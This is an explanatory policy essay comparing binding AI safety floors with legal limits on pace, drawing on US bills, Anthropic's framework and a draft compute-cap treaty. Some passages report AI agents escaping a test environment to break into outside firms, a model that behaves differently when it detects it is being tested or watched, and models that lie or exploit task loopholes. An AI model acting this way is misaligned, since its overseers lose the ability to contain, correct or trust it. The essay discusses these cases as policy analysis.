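# Safety floors and limits on pace as the object of binding AI law

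## Two kinds of binding rule and the two failures behind them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, the ones that might severely harm public safety. A government can write two kinds of binding rule for the handful of companies that build them. It can require every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, or it can forbid any training run above a set size, however careful the developer is.

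Both kinds of rule have been proposed in detail. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. A government could then block a dangerous model much as it grounds an unsafe aircraft, a comparison reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (2026). Under a rule of this kind, a company whose model passes may immediately start training one ten times larger. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead prohibits training above a fixed amount of computation, regardless of the company's safety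 record. Its drafters say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they use computation as a stand-in because nobody can test a system that does not yet exist.

### What the law counts, and whom it covers

The size of a training run means its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform while the model learns, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has generally meant a more capable model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind the top models grew about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. The treaty's drafters estimate that sixteen H100s, a type of data-centre chip, need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would take 160,000 such chips about a week.

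That larger number is the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Richer firms have heavier duties, and the top tier covers those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

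A statute can use a compute figure as a trigger, which determines which models fall under duties such as reporting and evaluation, or as a cap, which developers break the law by crossing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats it as a trigger. The treaty caps new training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's trigger, so a model far too small to be covered by the American bill could be illegal under the treaty.

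### The terms

A *safety floor* is the minimum safety practice that the law requires of every covered developer, however fast it develops models. Examples include a test that a model must pass before release and a minimum level of protection against the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

A *disclosure rule* is a duty to publish or report safety plans, tests or incidents, without a required level of safety. If a model does badly on a safety test, a disclosure rule requires the developer to report the result but allows it to release the model anyway, whereas a safety floor requires it to repair the model or hold it back. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats the two separately in its list of what a regulator would need: standards for developers to meet, registration and reporting so that the regulator can see what developers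 do, and some means of enforcing the standards, possibly a licence.

The FRONTIER Act consists mostly of disclosure rules, as do many of the statutes already enacted. Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had. The Act also has elements of a floor, since a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and a licensed outside verifier would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. The standard for "adequate" is rather loose, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

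A *pace limit* is a legal limit on how fast or how far AI capabilities may advance. For example, a *compute cap* forbids training runs above a stated amount of computation, and a *pause* temporarily stops the improvement of frontier capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests enforcing a pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running existing models for customers. It also describes gentler limits. One would reserve 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use, for their own AI research, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

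A *conditional halt* is a duty to stop training or deployment once a stated condition holds, and to stay stopped until another condition holds. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is an example, though it leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, internal use or release on a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the scale of catastrophe at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The think tank Institute for Progress gives "pacing" the same if-then form, which would involve specifying in advance which kinds of automated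 AI research are dangerous and moving resources away from them only if a company crosses the threshold.

| Rule | What it limits | When it binds | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Practice below a legal minimum, such as releasing a model that failed a test | At all times, for every covered developer | Advance as fast as it likes, once it meets the minimum |
| Disclosure rule | Secrecy about plans, tests and incidents | At set events, such as a release or an accident | Release a risky model, provided it reports the risk |
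| Pace limit (general term) | The speed or extent of capability gains | Whatever the developer's safety record | Sell existing models, do safety research, advance within the limit |
| Compute cap | The size of a training run | When a planned run would exceed the stated number of operations | Train smaller models; look for more efficient methods, unless another rule forbids it |
| Pause | All improvement of frontier capabilities | From a start date until the pause ends | Run existing models for customers |
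| Conditional halt | Training, deployment or both | Only after the trigger | Carry on as usual before the trigger; afterwards, work towards the conditions for lifting the halt |

A law contains a pace limit, and not just a safety floor, if it still holds back a developer that has taken every precaution the law names.

Most proposals fit one of these two kinds, but some have features of both. Anderljung and colleagues thought frontier models might come to need stricter safety standards, including one against large jumps in capability between one generation and the next, which is a pace limit in a list of safety practices. The AI Futures Project's favoured rule would cap the existential risk that each company may run, at perhaps 1 percent a month as judged by outside assessors. Its designers present it as the best form of pacing, but it works like a very demanding safety floor, because a company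 that could show its work was safe could go as fast as it liked.

A required share of compute for safety research can act as a safety floor or a limit on pace, depending on where the compute comes from. In the economist Li Gan's model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), every new capability arrives on its original date if the extra safety compute comes from what customers would have used, but later if it comes from capability research. One text can also contain both kinds of rule. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans systems above one compute threshold. Between that threshold and a lower one, it allows only developers that can show they follow proper safeguards.

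### Two ways for a race to go wrong

Suppose two developers each know that six more weeks of testing would catch a serious flaw in their next model. Each would run the tests if it could count on the other to do the same. Neither can, so both release early. This is *corner-cutting*, which means skipping known and available precautions to move faster or spend less than rivals. Both developers know which precaution to take, but they need a reason to take it that holds even when they are competing, and a law that binds both gives them one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes this as competitive pressure to deploy AI in unsafe ways even though doing so is in no one's interest.

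Now suppose that both developers' models pass these tests and every other test anyone has thought of. The models may still gain abilities that nobody understands well enough to test for, or that the rest of society has had no time to prepare for. In that case the developers have taken every known precaution, and the precautions are not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues list the difficulty of controlling systems much more intelligent than people as a source of risk separate from the race. Anderljung and colleagues raise a related worry that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. There is also little evidence on how quickly research can close the gap. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

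The lack of preparation is a problem even when a developer understands its model well. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. However careful Anthropic was, the people who maintain that software needed time to fix it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar point, saying that developers might have to pace themselves so that society could "harden" around new capabilities.

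*Recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, could make this second failure much worse. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, the successor does the same work better, and the interval between generations shrinks. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not show that AI development can run without people. Gan's scenario assumes that AI research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything, as at the start, when AI has just automated software engineering. If progress sped up that much, as much would change during a six-week test as used to change in sixty weeks.

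More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies raised this possibility in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that the effect on speed is hard to predict (letter reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down in case it ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a pause.

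Someone who objects to the AI race may have either failure in mind, and the word "race" is often unclear about which. A *capability race* is competition in which each developer advances faster than it would choose to if its rivals slowed too. A critic who thinks the known precautions would suffice doesn't object to speed itself, and would see only a fast-moving industry once every developer followed them. A critic who thinks nobody yet has adequate precautions would consider the race dangerous even if every developer carefully followed the known ones. A critic can also consistently hold both that competition leads developers to drop precautions they already have and that it leaves them less time to find the ones they lack.

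The second failure can occur without a race. A single developer with no rivals could still build AI systems faster than it learns to understand them, through ambition or bad judgment. A law that only removed competitive pressure would therefore not remove the danger.

Real incidents rarely show which failure caused them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Either failure could explain the escape. If OpenAI had left out containment measures it knew how to build, this was corner-cutting, and a safety floor would address it. If the agents got through the best containment available, a rule requiring that containment would have made no difference.

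### A safety floor is not a "federal floor"

In American debate, "floor" has a second meaning, which concerns when federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. Under "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one stand, while weaker ones are displaced, as Broadband Breakfast (2026) explains in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*. A federal ceiling, by contrast, forbids states to pass stricter laws.

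The FRONTIER Act has been central to this argument. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a new version with floor preemption instead. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Industry and privacy groups were still divided in December. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a tech trade association argued for one harmonised standard, while a privacy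 group argued for building on the strongest state laws.

A safety floor binds developers and a federal floor governs what legislatures may do, so a statute can have one without the other. An act that required only disclosure and let states demand more would set a federal floor but no safety floor. A strict testing law that barred states from adding requirements would set a safety floor and a federal ceiling. Even a compute cap could be a federal floor if states were free to set a lower cap. Gan uses "safety floor" differently, to mean a minimum share of compute for safety research, taken from what customers would otherwise have had.

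### Where the positions divide

Supporters of safety floors and supporters of pace limits disagree largely about which failure is more serious, and so about whether the precautions that matter already exist. But people who agree on that can still disagree about what a given rule would do. A strict enough floor might also slow development, since a test that no current model can pass has the effect of a pause, so the two kinds of rule may differ less than they seem to.

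Gan separates the danger of each month that a capable model is in use from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months but does not by itself change the steps, so it reduces the total danger only if people use the time to make the later steps safer.

Other disputes are practical. Legislatures may be willing to pass one kind of rule and not the other. Inspectors can count chips and operations more easily than they can judge the quality of a company's safety work, and judging that work may require an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. A country that acts alone may also let a rival take the lead, as opponents of an American slowdown argue about China. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal from American developers, so slowing the leader would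 slow the follower too. The strength of that reply affects which rules a country can sensibly adopt alone and which depend on *reciprocity*, a rival's acceptance of a limit in return for one's own.

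## The case for safety floors

A law that holds every developer to the same precautions takes away the advantage of cutting corners, and supporters of safety floors rest most of their case on this. They can point to OpenAI, which revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). A statute binding both companies would remove the reason for that exception, because the competitor could not lawfully release the system without the required precautions.

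Aircraft makers have faced the same pressure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max disaster of 2018, in which Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations because it needed to catch up with Airbus. The article treats this as a failure of self-regulation. But the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the Max, so the case also shows that a safety floor protects people only if the regulator learns what the manufacturer knows.

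### What a floor leaves alone

A safety floor still lets models that pass its tests reach the public, so people get their benefits. Dario Amodei gives those benefits a lot of weight in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay containing his June 2026 proposal. He expects AI to speed up medicine and energy research, and in those fields he worries more about regulators holding back progress than about their missing a danger. So he wants strict rules for the models and quicker approval for the drugs they help invent. A compute cap, by contrast, would stop a large training run even if the resulting model would have been harmless and useful.

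A floor can also be narrow. Amodei agrees with a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He would therefore let the government block a model only for one of four named risks, with protections against political favouritism. This limit gives the agency less room to make bad judgments about other matters.

A country can also set a safety floor without a rival's consent. If an American test stops an American model from helping someone make a pathogen, the public gains that protection whatever the law is in China. Anderljung and colleagues add that a country can apply its rules to the models its residents use, wherever the developer is based. A company then gains little by moving abroad, and foreign companies that want those customers have to comply. Amodei thinks international coordination would make the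 rules more effective and less burdensome, but he doesn't make it a condition. However, neither a domestic floor nor a domestic pace limit does anything about models that are trained and used abroad.

### From licences to disclosure and back to testing

The idea is older than the current bills. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed an initial set of standards. Developers would assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the models after release. For the riskiest systems, the group considered requiring a government licence to deploy a model and possibly another to develop one. They compared this with licensing in air travel, drug manufacturing, power generation and banking. They thought licensing could be excessive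 for the models of 2023 and warned that rules adopted too early might become hard to change.

Anthropic argued for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), but the disclosure laws it went on to support in California, New York and Illinois required less. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed statute might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Disclosure seemed the better first step. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules.

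By June 2026 Amodei thought that stage was over. His main evidence was Claude Mythos and its skill at finding software flaws. A disclosure rule could not keep such a model off the market. He had argued that a risk should take a definite shape before the law targets it, and cyber risk now had one. He was less sure about the other risks, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after. By his own standard, cyber risk was the only one of the four areas in his proposal that clearly qualified when he published it. The break-in at Hugging Face the following month arguably made loss of control the second.

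### Amodei's proposal, element by element

With the essay came a policy text, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in which Anthropic (2026) spells out the details.

The duties apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make more sense.

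Developers must test their models for four risks: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They must publish a risk report covering all their models at least every six months. When they release a materially more capable model, they must also publish a document about it, called a system card. Within six months of the law's enactment, they must engage an independent evaluator, who sees the unredacted reports, uses the company's most capable models, and says in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's risk assessment. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the good ones at random.

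**Blocking.** Amodei's essay calls for the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. The framework more tentatively offers legislators a set of options. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or lacked the time or access to do the job properly, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, forbid further model releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go through a court, and could forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

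**Security.** Developers protect model weights and training systems against outsiders and disloyal staff, and hire people to test their defences by attacking them. The protection required depends on how much harm a theft would do, but the text sets no specific level.

**Incident reporting.** Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. The Hugging Face break-in may not count. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were in a test that prompted them to attack computer systems. The clause on deception excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

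Anthropic's proposal leaves open whether the law should include the power to block, which would make the proposal a safety floor. The provisions common to every version, including penalties for false statements and for failing to test, publish or report, would by themselves create only a disclosure rule. Anthropic says that legislators could begin with a lighter approach and revisit the question later.

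### Support in Congress

Some lawmakers who want binding safeguards reject slowing AI down. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, both told a conference on October 8, 2026, that a slowdown was not viable. Guthrie opposed both a moratorium and inaction. He argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop, so Congress should deal with specific threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Lieu wanted a consistent federal framework. Both supported requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down a dangerous system. When House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair in November, he was already drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

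Another bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to a floor. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, and could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

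Some members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump still prefers that the industry police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Guthrie's point about China is a reason to doubt that one country should limit its own pace, but it doesn't show that a safety floor would be enough. That depends on what a floor can require.

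### Precautions that nobody can specify

A law can require developers to encrypt model weights or to test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, because engineers know how to do these things and an inspector can check that they did. But if it required them to make sure that a highly capable system never escapes human control, they would not know how to comply, and an inspector would not know what to look for.

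The strongest objection to floors is that the gravest dangers may be ones that nobody can yet measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that two of the four risk areas in a plan OpenAI published in June 2026, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no accepted method of measurement. Anthropic's list includes nearly the same two. Khan adds that even tests for cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods, and that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define binds no one until the measurement exists. The Gottheimer bill avoids the worst of this problem by covering only cyberattacks and weapons, but it leaves out the risks that supporters of pace limits worry about most.

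The available tests may also be getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

This weakens the comparison with aircraft. An airliner performs the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, and engineers have long experience of how airliners fail. A certified aircraft also changes little between flights. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a language model, by contrast, can gain abilities after release when users train it on new data, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it.

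A more important difference is that the Anthropic and OpenAI proposals leave out the burden of proof that aviation and drug law place on the company. An airliner's manufacturer must show that the design meets the standard before the plane carries passengers, and a drug company must do the same before it sells a drug. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that had done its paperwork and given a qualified evaluator enough time and access could release a model unless someone found a significant risk. An inconclusive result like Astra's would seem to permit release. OpenAI's plan is weaker still. Khan notes that its government evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late.

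A practical reason for dropping it is that a true equivalent of drug approval would severely limit the pace of AI development. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and AI companies now release new models within months of each other.

### Danger before release

Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, and by then the company has trained it and has probably been using it internally. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to deploy might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also test models with small groups and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release a model, preferring to use it privately and sell its output.

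The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, Broadband Breakfast notes, so a test required only before release would have come too late. Automated AI research makes this problem worse, because a model that designs its own successors works inside the company, which never has to sell it. Anthropic's framework requires risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. But the remedies it lists are fines for deployment, bans on further deployment and limits on the use of deployed models, and none clearly lets an agency stop a training run.

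### Floors that cover training and rise over time

Supporters can reply that these are faults in particular drafts. Other laws already regulate dangerous work before there is any product to sell. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it may fly, and laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors. Anderljung and colleagues give both examples and sketch an AI equivalent. Before a training run, a developer would have to secure its systems against theft, assess the risks, and use smaller versions of the model to predict what the full one could do. During the run, which can last months, the developer would stop at intervals to test the partly trained model. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 94 percent agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before training. In *We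 Must Pace the Frontier*, a later call for slower capability gains, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models.

The reply answers the complaint about timing well. If the law had required a stated level of containment for internal tests, that requirement would have applied to OpenAI in July, though the agents might have got past the containment anyway.

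A floor is less effective against the complaint about unknown precautions, but it can still help. It can require developers to look for dangers, for instance by paying outsiders to search for them, and specify what they must do if the search is inconclusive. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer with inconclusive results should restrict who gets the model's weights and watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for twelve months, before treating the model as safe. Such a rule would have given the verdict on Astra some legal consequence, though it would still have allowed the release.

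A legislature can also let the standard rise as knowledge improves. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the coverage rules every year and that risk reports become more frequent if progress speeds up. But agencies may not move fast enough. American law requires them to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, and Khan points to a 2022 statute on reporting cyber incidents whose key definition officials had not settled four years later. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, Amodei warns that under a fixed list, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can revise its list much faster than a legislature can. An agency with broad discretion could keep up better, but Amodei wants narrow discretion to prevent abuse.

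Even a very quick agency can raise the floor only as far as current knowledge allows. If a model proves dangerous in a way that no known precaution addresses, the agency must either let the work continue or forbid it until somebody finds one, and such a ban would act much like a pause. Amodei allowed for this in June, when he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need more aggressive rules. His example was biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But he thought it too early to write those rules.

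## The case for legal limits on pace

Even a rising safety floor cannot require precautions that nobody has found. Supporters of pace limits therefore want the law to hold back AI capabilities until researchers find those precautions.

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the compute cap. They define *superintelligence* as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, which many AI companies say they want to build. They doubt safety rules because of how developers make AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Developers do not code the model's goals directly, and they cannot give it a particular goal by editing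 those numbers. Researchers use *alignment* to mean making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. Current models fall short of this. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick them into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users.

Scher and colleagues expect the much harder problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. The comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because aviation regulators learned many of their rules from crashes. If people cannot recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligent system, no agency will be able to write new rules in response. Scher and colleagues also think a government licence wouldn't help, because regulators and international standards bodies know no more about aligning such a system than the companies do.

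The argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest put the chance lower. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent risk of extinction deserves at least as much caution.

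Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait to act until the danger is closer, because nobody can predict at what point in its development a model will become dangerous. Waiting too long would also make regulation harder. Controlling training is enough until a dangerous model exists. After that, the law must also control who runs the model and for what, which takes much more intrusive supervision.

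Another reply is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, a central hope of one of Anthropic's research teams. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. But they worry that a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and that people may have no good reason to trust a stronger system's answers.

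These arguments show that nobody can know in advance that a safety floor would be enough, not that one would fail. That matters a great deal to someone who thinks AI companies should carry the same burden of proof as aircraft makers, and much less to someone who would wait for evidence of danger before forbidding anything.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The demand for a limit has changed since it first attracted wide attention. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The companies kept training, and governments imposed no moratorium.

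In October 2025 another group of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed period and would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Tens of thousands of people signed.

The later demand would forbid less, because companies could keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence. But the ban could last much longer, since its end depends on a scientific result that may take decades or never come. The six-month pause in the 2023 letter made sense only if researchers could do the necessary work in about that time.

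*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a U.S. Senate bill, reproduces passages from both appeals as supporting evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March 2026. It would have limited the supply of computing power by stopping the construction of new AI data centres. By September Sanders had called for an outright ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

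### A treaty that caps compute and research

The draft treaty, published in November 2025, shows how the prohibition in the October statement could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern the agreement through an executive council, which other countries could join later.

The treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require the coalition's approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring. To prevent undetected large runs, the treaty also bans anyone from assembling more computing power than that of sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need nearly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

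The cap is lower than the compute used to train some models already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both could stay in use, but a new training run of either size would be illegal. The drafters chose such a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a cap that is too high would permit the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent, while one that is too low would rule out some useful models. The parties could change the number during negotiations or afterwards.

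Because of the same uncertainty, the drafters settle for compute as a stand-in for capability. AI chips are specialised and expensive enough for inspectors to track. But a cap on compute is an imprecise limit on danger, since a training run under the cap could still produce a more dangerous system than anyone expected.

Existing models are a particular difficulty because a developer can improve them through *post-training*, further training that usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, or by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Scher and colleagues regard a breakthrough in either method as a major risk to the treaty, because it might make a model trained lawfully years earlier dangerous at little extra cost.

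They would therefore restrict research as well as training. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cap on compute alone would weaken every year. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven on its own. An approach unrelated to current methods might need so little compute that it would fall under any cap. The treaty would forbid research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade monitoring. It would exempt AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

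The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and because states already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison is imperfect because research on building warheads has few peaceful uses, while a better way to train a language model is useful to nearly everyone who works with one. Officials would have to decide case by case which ordinary computer science research to forbid.

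The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree on which methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with care. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer that governments prepare for a longer one, which can be ended early, because a short halt may expire before the problem is solved.

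### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both versions went to committee. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the Act, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Act combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

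Drawing on the Sanders bill and its official summary, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the treaty's cap, so a company could still train a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's proposed framework uses the same compute figure, but only to trigger duties, while the Sanders bill makes crossing it illegal while the pause lasts.

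The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy those they had not yet released. The ban on modification may be too broad, because developers often fix a safety fault by fine-tuning the model, and the rule as The Standard describes it would seem to prevent that too.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before deploying a model. This safety floor would replace the pause, and companies with charters could advance as fast as the rules allowed.

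This is an odd place to stop for anyone who accepts the strong form of the argument for pace limits, because the pause could end once the government was ready, even without scientific progress. A department that hired quickly and wrote down the precautions engineers already know could end the pause within a year without any progress on the control problem. Slow hiring would prolong the pause without making anyone safer. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no earliest or latest date for ending the pause. Much would depend on the president, who would appoint the head of the department. President Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. An administration with that view could write weak rules and declare the work finished.

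Only another act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence; the new department could not do so by rule. The ban would cover anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds people who fund one.

The ban also applies whether or not the system is safe. Casar defends it as a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, but its definition of superintelligence depends on what a system can do. If researchers solved alignment and agreed unanimously that a design was controllable, building it could still be a crime. The October 2025 statement and the draft treaty would both allow the work to resume at that point.

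The pause makes sense if the main thing missing is a regulator, while the ban makes sense if no regulator could ever be good enough. A person can hold both views, accepting a safety floor for advanced AI and a ban on anything beyond human control. But the Act itself doesn't limit how fast companies can move from one level to the other. After the pause, a chartered company could approach the forbidden level as quickly as the department's rules allow.

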